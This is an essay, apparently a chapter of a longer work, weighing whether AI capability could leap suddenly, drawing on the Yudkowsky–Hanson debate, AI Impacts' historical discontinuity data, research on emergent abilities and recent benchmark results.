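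Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, converted this time scale to the history of AI. Seven million years is 1.4 percent of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4 percent of the history of AI is about one year. He called the comparison very unlikely and forced. Perhaps more telling, he observed that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but had little effect. Either there is a threshold somewhere above the chimpanzee, or size was not what mattered most.

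In 2008 Yudkowsky himself thought the evidence only "lightly" suggested a machine that becomes far more powerful when it gets its last gear. The last gear could not literally have been missing from an otherwise complete machine, because each intermediate animal had to survive and five million years is long enough for many adaptations. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guessed that modeling other apes improved our ancestors' models of themselves, which helped to produce language, which produced politics, which rewarded wit. Such a cascade can still be fast, but it is a sum of many improvements, so it gives less support to the idea of a single discovery.

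Christiano's main reply is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, because their success depends very little on these. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at them could therefore go unselected for millions of years. He expects progress to be continuous on whatever evolution or an engineer is optimizing, and sudden jumps only on other measures. Alexander compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so they should not overlook such an obvious gain.

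AI Impacts argues that evolution selected for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and that it is quite unclear whether humans are disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids were. Breeding apes for humanlike success could probably have produced chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat worse.

This reply greatly weakens the argument from evolution to AI, and it convinced Alexander that the analogy should not count for much. Yudkowsky conceded that the curve of generality should look at least somewhat different when people are optimizing for it. Still, a small change in a brain's design can open up a huge range of abilities. Developers also optimize for what they can measure. If an important ability has no benchmark and earns no money in its early stages, they might neglect it, much as evolution did not select for science.

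Another reply, suggested by AI Impacts, is that humans may owe their success more to vastly superior group intelligence, through cultural innovations such as language, than to superior individual minds. Nobody raised without language or teachers could build a nuclear plant. People with brains much like ours lived for many tens of thousands of years before anyone did physics, and what changed in the meantime was the knowledge they passed on. That seems much closer to Hanson's thousands of small insights than to a single discovery.

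Even so, something in human biology made cumulative culture possible, since chimpanzees raised among people do not learn physics. As Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff*, "4 chimps != 1 human". But if language was the threshold for our ancestors, AI has probably already crossed it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science need not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some of both from the start. They think other missing pieces might be thresholds, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training.

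AI Impacts argues that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they get near general AI, so there will be no unused threefold increase left to surprise anyone. The history of OpenAI's models fits this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares give 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, for GPT-2, 175 billion for GPT-3 and an unofficial 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is about five quadruplings in four years. The models improved a great deal, but no single quadrupling changed them as much as the last quadrupling of brain size changed apes. Parameters are not neurons, though, and the next quadrupling could be different.

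### Thresholds and new paradigms

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer base their argument on a jump in the technology. They compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron triggers the release of more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and runs away if it produces slightly more. At an average of 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after ten thousand generations, while at 1.001 they grow to about 22 billion. Adding a little uranium raises the average smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001, with no new physics involved.

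The comparison shows that a smooth chart of AI ability is compatible with a sudden change in what AI does. It does not show that intelligence has such a threshold. A physicist can define a pile's multiplication factor and measure how close it is to one, but Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are or how near we are to them. Their best candidate is the point at which AI systems can build smarter ones. That is a feedback loop, and it does not require general intelligence to come from a single discovery.

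The neuroscience-minded AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as about a hundred million repeating units running more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into a rather small genome. Yet eight billion brains built from those same instructions can learn industrial design, or how to pilot a new robot, without anyone first running a research project to adapt them.

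Byrnes expects that with a more brain-like method, one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which extrapolates from language models, that step takes millions. He expects a sharp takeoff even if the AI does nothing to improve itself, and guessed that general AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. An interviewer who was surprised by a new version of the coding agent Claude Code later arranged a conversation with him, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, in which he still described brain-like AI as qualitatively different.

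Christiano objects that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but lists a few, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof that looks simple in hindsight can still be hard to find.

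Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* raised a different objection in the comments. Several newer network designs, such as RWKV and Mamba, match the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but none substantially beats it. One commenter inferred that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might be common to the whole approach, in which case a method outside it could do much better. Others doubted that the cortex is the key to general intelligence. If what language models lack corresponds to deeper regions of the brain, general AI might look like a language model with a few extra parts.

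Byrnes's numbers rest mostly on his own reading of neuroscience, and nobody has a working system that supports them. He does show that a far more efficient learner is possible, since the human brain is one. But the first artificial version wouldn't necessarily be nearly complete. It might be as poor as early neural networks were and need years of tinkering.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander grants that general AI may need a new paradigm and asks how long one would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will last about T more. His estimates follow from setting the chance that the wait ends within the next t years at t/(T + t). The transformer was nine years old, so an equally important advance had a 50 percent chance of arriving within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. An advance as big as deep learning,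 which he dates to 2010, had a 25 percent chance of arriving within about five years. These estimates are rough because each is based on a single interval, but they make it hard to argue that a missing insight must put general AI far off.

Alexander does not expect the insight to cause a jump. In the past, he writes, new paradigms let scaling continue after extra computing power had stopped improving results under the old ones. Laboratories have little reason to gamble on an alternative while language models are still improving. So a new paradigm will most likely start when the old one stalls, and he expects progress to continue from there at the same rate.

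Another of Alexander's points supports the opposite conclusion. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and most of that time went into scaling up. The data centers for a new method would already exist, so developers could give it in months the computing power that transformers acquired over years. Alexander mentions this to show that a new paradigm need not cause a delay. But if the new method were also a thousand times more efficient, as Byrnes expects, it would start far above the level language models had reached.

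### How language models became general

Language models are the first machines to handle a very wide range of intellectual tasks, and their development doesn't fit either side of the 2008 debate very well.

Hanson's account of knowledge has held up poorly. Cyc never became a general intelligence, while language models learned from the ordinary writing that he expected machines to master only later. Learning mainly to predict the next word enabled them to translate, program and converse, without a separate research effort for each. In 2021 Yudkowsky counted GPT-3's generality as a refutation of Hanson, and he was right on this point.

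The generality of language models didn't come from a small group with a secret. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* wrote that Yudkowsky "way overrated" clever algorithms compared with adding resources. Alexander lists six landmarks in the development of modern language models, from the first neural networks in the 1950s to step-by-step reasoning in 2024. None of them turned narrow systems into general ones by itself. The transformer is the best candidate for a decisive secret, but its inventors published it.

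Yudkowsky asked Christiano in 2021 whether the transformer had made the graphs of progress jump. Christiano thought any jump was small compared with the effect of ever-larger models, though he had only one good graph in mind. Byrnes points to a 2020 study in which transformers and the older LSTM networks follow different curves as computing power grows, so the design did matter. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the transformer looks like a modest improvement on a graph, but they stress that AI became qualitatively more useful. These views are compatible, because a somewhat better method backed by rapidly growing computing power can transform what machines do within a few years without breaking the trend.

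The order of events also counts against the idea that generality is the last missing piece. If it were, it would arrive late and make systems very capable, but language models became general early, while they were still weak. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that GPT-3 had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality" and was not as smart as a chimpanzee. He found it plausible that the first general systems would be weaker than people, but saw no reason why it should then take at least five years to get anywhere really interesting. In the more than six years since GPT-3 appeared, language models have become far more capable through a long series of releases, not in a matter of weeks.

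Byrnes would answer that this history is about the wrong method. He argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge should limit what they can do. In mathematics they have already passed that limit. When his essay came out in 2025, a commenter who works with mathematics complained that OpenAI's model o3 gave a faulty argument at least 95 percent of the time when asked to prove anything nontrivial. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that no person had proved before. Mathematics is a favorable case, because a computer can check the answers and a model can learn from the results. Byrnes's own test is whether an AI can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help, and success at proofs is weak evidence that an AI could do this.

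The success of language models also doesn't rule out a much more efficient method. A child learns to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on. One commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 in 2030. At those prices, thousands of research groups could afford to look for the brain's method, including many that no one monitors.

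## How often has a technology leapt ahead of its own trend?

Rohin Shah based his 5 percent chance of a sudden leap on the record of other technologies, which AI Impacts spent several years compiling. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) contains 21 case studies, from Egyptian pyramids to particle accelerators, and follows 38 trends. Ten events each put at least one measure more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend.

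### Turning a leap into years

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They gathered these by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs and offering rewards. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* put the rewards at $50 to $500 for a strong example. The researchers then looked for historical data on something each invention might have improved, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They skipped measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They set many suggestions aside for lack of data and had not finished investigating about fifty.

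For each new record, they estimated how fast the measure had been improving until then, usually treating the trend as a straight line or an exponential. They worked out how many years of progress the record represented at that rate, then subtracted the years that had passed. A measure that stands still for a century and then suddenly catches up with its trend therefore scores zero. They called a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred "large".

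The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic is a good example for calculating the size of a leap by hand. In August 1841 the fastest crossing averaged 10.98 knots, and by the fall of 1909 ocean liners had raised the record to 26.06 knots. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a converted bomber at about 106 knots.

- Past rate: (26.06 − 10.98) / 68.1 years = 0.2213 knots per year
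- Improvement: 106 − 26.06 = 79.94 knots
- Years of past progress: 79.94 / 0.2213 = 361
- Years that had actually passed: about 10
- Discontinuity: 351 years

This treats the ships' progress as a straight line. If we assume exponential growth instead, the liners were gaining about 1.3 percent a year, and the same flight was only about 101 years ahead. So the size of a jump depends heavily on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier points.

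How much a jump means also depends on how many earlier data points there are. By the same arithmetic, Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed, but there was hardly any earlier data to set that trend. AI Impacts therefore calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. The printing press put book production well over a century ahead, but it was not judged robust, because the data had only one figure for every fifty or hundred years and nearby centuries showed jumps almost as big.

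AI Impacts found 88 substantial jumps in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. The 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

Some accounts give the number of trends as 37. That figure comes from the opening of *Discontinuous progress in history*, an update by Grace (2020), but the update's statistics and summary use 38. Katja Grace, one of the investigation's main authors, does not explain the difference, which looks like a slip. She reports that 53 percent of the trends had a jump, which matches 20 out of 38, whereas 20 out of 37 would be 54 percent.

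| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
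| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
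| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Of the robust jumps that have a firm number, the largest came from nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT to roughly twice, weight for weight. An early atomic bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure.

The transatlantic telegraph's jump in speed at first applied only to short messages. Before 1858, a message from New York to London took more than a week by ship. The first cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, and Grace notes that at that speed a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed within weeks, and the next one came eight years later.

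The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Its owners never filled the cargo holds and eventually sold the ship, which then laid the second telegraph cable. Apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

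### From a count to a base rate

Large, robust jumps occurred in 32 percent of the trends, at an average rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year. The sample was biased toward jumps, because people suggested cases that looked abrupt and the researchers chose measures on which a jump seemed likely. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technologies in general.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, including those of candles, condoms and roller coasters, and read briefly about each to judge whether it had made a leap. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the leaps, or 24 percent of the sample, seemed big. He guessed a third of those would prove large and robust on closer study, which he rounded to a 10 percent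 chance for any one technology. For AI he raised this to 30 percent, with a chance of 2 percent a year if AI is the kind of technology that leaps at all. He admitted he had no principled way to make this adjustment.

Even those figures are for the chance of a leap at *some* point in a technology's history. A reader commenting on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a discussion among safety researchers, objected that the relevant chance is that of a leap just as AI becomes general, which must be lower. Sempere's numbers for AI give about a 5 percent chance of a leap in any particular decade, close to Shah's starting point. Sempere's unadjusted numbers give about 1 percent.

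The count could also be too low as a guide to AI. AI Impacts examined some trends only over short periods, and its robustness test excludes real leaps when the records are poor. Sempere thought it absurd to leave out the fall in book prices after Gutenberg.

A bigger problem is that counting in years hides large improvements in a fast-moving field. A ten-year jump is an improvement of about 10 percent in a measure that grows by 1 percent a year, but about a thousandfold in one that doubles every year. A system sixteen times better than any before it would be only four years ahead of the doubling trend, too little for AI Impacts to record. It is therefore less reassuring that neither of the two AI trends in the study had a ten-year jump. Chess programs were once four or five years ahead, and AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images, was a few years ahead of a trend only two years long.

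A commenter replying to Sempere estimated that a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, when the biggest AI projects cost about $100 million. Spending ten thousand times as much would put the project slightly less than four years ahead, because the computing power behind leading AI systems was growing so fast. The commenter took this as a reason not to expect a discontinuity, though most people would call a ten-thousandfold increase sudden, whatever the trend.

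Another commenter rejected the whole exercise, arguing that a researcher with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from can make anything look continuous. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. That is a fair question about how people outside a field experience change, but it doesn't address whether the technology leapt ahead of its own trend. If the trend was smooth and nobody outside the field was watching it, outsiders simply noticed the progress late.

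### Where the leaps came from

Some of the leaps happened when slow progress on one measure reached the level needed to affect another. In 1903 the Wright brothers' airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of record-breaking liners in 1909. Airplanes became much faster between 1903 and 1919, but this did not affect the transatlantic speed record until one could fly the 1,600 miles without stopping. The record then reflected all those gains in speed at once.

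The ballistic missile is an even clearer case. It flies unpowered most of the way, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far above any earlier speed for delivering a weapon. Grace points out that anyone who plotted the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. An AI ability could likewise improve for years without anyone using it, because systems fail some other requirement. Observers could predict the jump if they measured the ability separately.

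Nuclear weapons are a weaker example of a threshold than they seem. Yudkowsky and Soares use the nuclear chain reaction as a model for AI, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the size of the leap to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction.

A sudden increase in effort might be another cause. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* recounts that physicists mostly came to think an atomic bomb plausible from about 1939, and that within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 percent of a year's GDP on building one. The money probably contributed to the speed, but the government may have spent so much because physicists could already see how large the leap would be.

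The jumps were also concentrated in measures that few people had tried hard to improve. Sixteen of the trends describe a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and they averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that came close to measuring how well a product serves its purpose had a large jump. The Paris Gun, for example, threw shells 42 kilometers high because the Germans wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and were willing to sacrifice accuracy and payload.

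AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that jumps are less likely in measures people care about, because people search hard for improvements and usually find plenty of small ones. The atomic bomb fits this pattern. Its energy per unit of weight jumped by thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but in 2014 dollars, an additional bomb around 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT itself cost about $10,000 a ton. (The TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so the comparison is rough.) If AI follows this pattern, jumps are least likely in what customers pay for and most likely in abilities that no developer is trying to improve. The evidence is thin because only three trends measured overall value, and they were hard to measure.

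Leaps tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress, which is the most interesting pattern for the idea of a knee. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a leap. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the leap of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace warns that someone should check this count before relying on it. If it holds, a leap in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward rather than a return to the old trend.

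### Two reasons AI might be different

A base rate matters less if AI is unlike other technologies. The argument from human evolution is one reason to think so, and the ease of copying software is another. Training usually takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so a laboratory that had built one general AI would already have the hardware to run a huge number of copies at little extra cost. The world's supply of intelligence could then leap almost overnight.

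AI Impacts thinks the argument rests on a confusion. It answers that nearly every product, especially software, is expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but most of them already have one that is only slightly worse. Copying could multiply the effect of a leap in quality, but it can't cause the leap.

That answer holds if many copies of a slightly worse system are already doing the same work. It is weaker if the previous system fell just short of being usable without supervision. A small improvement could then put millions of copies to work on jobs that none could do alone before, although people and machines working together would make the change less sudden.

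The other argument is that a new kind of technology can start high on some measure. The first airplane, for example, was already about 40 feet wide, and airplane width did not have to grow gradually from zero. AI Impacts leaves such first steps out of its count, because the first of anything is infinitely far ahead of a trend at zero. General AI would be very novel, so it might start high on a measure that matters a great deal.

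The reply is that anything important usually affects a broader measure that people were already improving. An AI with a new trait that could transform the economy would also cause a jump in a broad measure such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and large jumps in such measures are rare.

History mostly supports this reply. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that first versions are almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, Alcock and Brown crash-landed in Ireland after the first nonstop transatlantic flight, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save its first patient. Improvement then tends to be quick. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945, but after the invention of the laser it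 doubled every six months for more than fifteen years.

Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception. Secrecy, haste and scarce materials forced the Manhattan Project to solve most of the practical problems before its first test. He thinks a government that spent billions of dollars on AI might likewise produce a first version that is already dangerous. But he did not check his patterns rigorously, and he gave even odds that at least one was mostly wrong.

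None of these arguments persuaded AI Impacts that a large discontinuity in AI is more likely than "the extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it considers the question open. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Grace added that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the matter disagreed. AI Impacts' judgment relied on only about five verified jumps of more than ten years ahead of trend. After a fuller count in 2020, Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. "Extremely low" therefore now seems too strong, at least for jumps in general.

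AI Impacts would take the idea of starting high more seriously if it found that valuable technologies had often started high, or that one had started high on an important measure without moving any broader measure. It would also expect more jumps around general AI if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that played several board games with the same system, may be such a case, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether it was ahead of a trend or whether anyone had worked on that measure before.

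## Do AI abilities appear suddenly as systems reach human level?

At first, language models seemed to show the kind of jump AI Impacts was looking for. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" on tasks where small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition, that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialized coding tasks among these abilities.

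"Suddenly" here describes change with model size, not with time. Suppose two neighboring models in a comparison differ tenfold in computing power. A laboratory that quadruples its computing power every year needs twenty months to increase it tenfold. An ability that grew steadily over those months would seem to jump to anyone who tested only the two models.

### How scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers scored the tests. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly right answer. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per digit, that rises to 33 percent, and at 95 percent, to 77 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general mechanism. A model's underlying score rises smoothly with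 size, but the benchmark records only whether that score exceeds a threshold, so the recorded result can jump from 0 to 1.

More recent work accepts this explanation for only some of the jumps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, point to sharp changes in measures that have no pass mark, some of them within a single training run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pre-training loss (how badly they predict text) instead of their size. Abilities appeared once the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained under continuous scoring.

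The best-understood sharp change is in how models learn to use their context. Early in training, a model that reads "A B C A B" predicts the next letter from how common each letter is overall. Later it learns to look back at what followed "A B" the first time, using components called induction heads. Researchers measure how much the extra context helps by comparing the model's prediction error at the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) with its error at the 50th. Barez and colleagues recount that this continuous measure changes abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall error curve shows only a small bump. When researchers altered the network so that induction heads could form within a single layer, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, which is good evidence that induction heads cause the jump.

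Even sharp changes like this one can have gradual causes. In controlled experiments, many induction heads developed slowly, and their contributions added up to a steep change in the whole network. The same pattern appears in "grokking", where a small network memorizes its arithmetic exercises, fails on new ones for a long time and then suddenly solves them. Measurements inside the network show the general solution developing throughout the period of failure. Such measurements might provide early warning, but Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the demonstrations so far were made after the fact, by people who already knew what to look for.

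A rival explanation is that many of the reported jumps come from one underlying skill, in-context learning, which is the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also reviews a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, which attributed the jumps to a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the related argument that in-context learning improves predictably with model size. It also points out that some researchers call an ability emergent merely because nobody trained the model for it. Such an ability may develop gradually even if it surprises the model's developers.

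None of these findings links sudden changes to human-level ability. Induction heads form early in training, when a model can do very little that a person would pay for. The research shows individual abilities sometimes appearing abruptly, but it doesn't show many of them appearing together when a system becomes as capable as a person.

### A hundred steps in a row

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task has n steps, an AI system gets each one right with probability p, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the system completes the task with probability pⁿ.

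| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A user with 100-step tasks would see a useless system become fairly dependable if its reliability on single steps rose from 95 to 99.9 percent. The error rate per step would fall by a factor of fifty, though the change can look minor to an engineer who tests single steps and compares the two percentages.

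If q is the error rate per step and is small, the chance of success is close to e^(−nq), which equals one half when n is about 0.69/q. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task that the system completes half the time. (Measured in skilled-human time, this length is the system's time horizon.)

Suppose a system's error rate per step starts at 5 percent and halves every year. Its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 0.6 percent to 8, 28, 53, 73 and 86 percent over five years, which is steep but not sudden. The system reaches 50 percent on 10-step tasks more than three years before it does so on 100-step tasks, and 1,000-step tasks take over three years more. In this example, success rises at a different time for each task length, so there is no moment when all tasks become possible together.

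Self-correction could make the change faster. If a system with 95 percent reliability per step catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99.5 percent, and its success rate on 100 steps rises from 0.6 to 61 percent. Repeatedly halving the error rate would take more than three years to achieve the same improvement. Self-correction seems the most plausible way for chained steps to produce a real jump. But it also comes in degrees, and a system that repairs only half of its mistakes would complete all 100 steps 8 percent of the time.

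The table's figures also depend on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If a model misunderstands an assignment at the outset, most of its later steps will be wrong, and doing each one more carefully will not fix the result. For the same average reliability, a model whose mistakes cluster like this will complete more tasks than the table shows, but making its individual steps more reliable will help it less.

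### When only a finished job counts

For a forecaster, a jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring is mostly a scoring effect, since plotting the error rate per step makes it possible to anticipate the jump. But all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to score for a user who needs the whole task done, such as a tax return with every box filled in correctly.

Two tests of office and freelance work show how much the scoring method matters. The AA-Briefcase benchmark gives models multi-week projects to complete from thousands of emails, chat threads and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, met a larger share of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3 percent of the tasks. If every task had twenty criteria (a number invented for illustration), a model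 that met each one 84 percent of the time would meet all of them on about 3 percent of tasks. Someone who saw only the 3 percent figure would badly underestimate how close the model came to finishing many of the other tasks.

The Remote Labor Index counts a freelance project as completed only if human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects when the benchmark was released. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Fable 5. These later results used better supporting software as well as newer models. Progress is fast, but even a strict pass mark allows intermediate scores because some projects are much easier than others.

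Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crashing waves", in which AI abruptly masters a small set of tasks, from "rising tides", in which it improves continuously across many. In preliminary results from more than 17,000 evaluations by workers, covering over 3,000 text-based job tasks, they found substantial evidence for rising tides and little for crashing waves. They note that recent work by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, suggests otherwise. We should expect their result even if AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at each task, as long as it does so at different times for different tasks. The share of tasks it can do would still rise smoothly.

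AI Impacts extends its case against sudden jumps in value to thresholds like these. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets flew at just over 500 meters per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump. AI shows some signs of this. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 cost over $31 per task and DeepSeek V4 Flash about four cents. At a 3 percent success rate, Fable's fully correct projects cost roughly $1,000 each, not including the cost of checking which ones are correct.

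But a high price may not last long enough to make the transition gradual. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Astra, a model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, controlled robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With new control software and the same model, successful attempts rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, and the average processing cost fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the result shows how a system can cross a practical threshold without any improvement in the model.

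### From novice to best in the world

AI would also seem to reach human level suddenly if the gap between a novice and the best human were small. A machine that took decades to match the novice could then overtake everyone within months. AI Impacts doubts that the gap is so small. It argues that people vary widely in skill, so even "competing with humans" is not a single threshold. It would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow on some dimension of cognitive ability that is important everywhere.

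In chess and Go, the range between beginner and champion was wide, and programs took decades to cross it. Programs could play a full game of chess at roughly a beginner's level by the late 1950s, and a computer beat Kasparov about forty years later. In Go, a program beat complete beginners in the late 1960s, and AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol nearly half a century after that. If a chess beginner is rated 1,000 and a world champion 2,800, the rating formula implies odds of more than 30,000 to one in the champion's favor, and a program that gains 50 points a year needs 36 years to close that gap.

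AI improved much faster at mathematics. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems, the hardest of which make up Tier 4. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, up from a best score of about 5 percent when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the new score as 98 percent. The odds of solving a problem went from about 19 to 1 against to about 40 to 1 in favor. If the problems were chess opponents, all with the same fixed rating, that change would equal a gain of more than 1,100 rating points in fourteen months. At 50 points a year, the same gain would take over twenty years.

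The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version in June 2026. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The change of version has little effect on the comparison. Even if 42 percent of the Tier 4 problems had originally been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5 percent on the whole set would have solved only about 9 percent of the sound ones.

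A bigger limitation is that Tier 4 covers only the upper part of the human range, since a person who could solve even 5 percent of its problems would already be far better at mathematics than most people. It also can no longer measure how far AI has gone beyond that range. GPT-3, which got most four-digit additions wrong in 2020, is a better starting point for tracking progress across the whole range. About six years later, AI systems were proving theorems that no person had proved.

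Six years is much shorter than the four decades chess took, but it is hardly a jump. The comparison also doesn't show that AI sped up *because* it reached human level. The time needed to cross the human range depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI is improving, and AI as a whole was improving much faster in the 2020s than chess programs were in the 1970s. Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case for AI because its answers can be checked.

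### Far ahead in most things, still behind in some

General AI has to do many things, and no system improves at all of them equally. AI Impacts examines an argument that this unevenness would make general AI arrive abruptly. To replace a person at a job, a system must be good enough at every part of it. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, most of its other skills will be far better than the job requires. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for all conditions might be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles, so cyclists could suddenly become much safer when such cars became common.

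Suppose, for illustration, that every skill of an AI system doubles each year on some measure, and that the typical skill reaches human level in 2026 and the weakest in 2031. By 2031 the typical skill is 32 times human level. The first system that can do everything a person can do is therefore far better than people at most things, even though no skill improved suddenly. AGI arrives in 2026 if it means doing *most* tasks as well as people, and in 2031 if it means doing *every* task as well as people.

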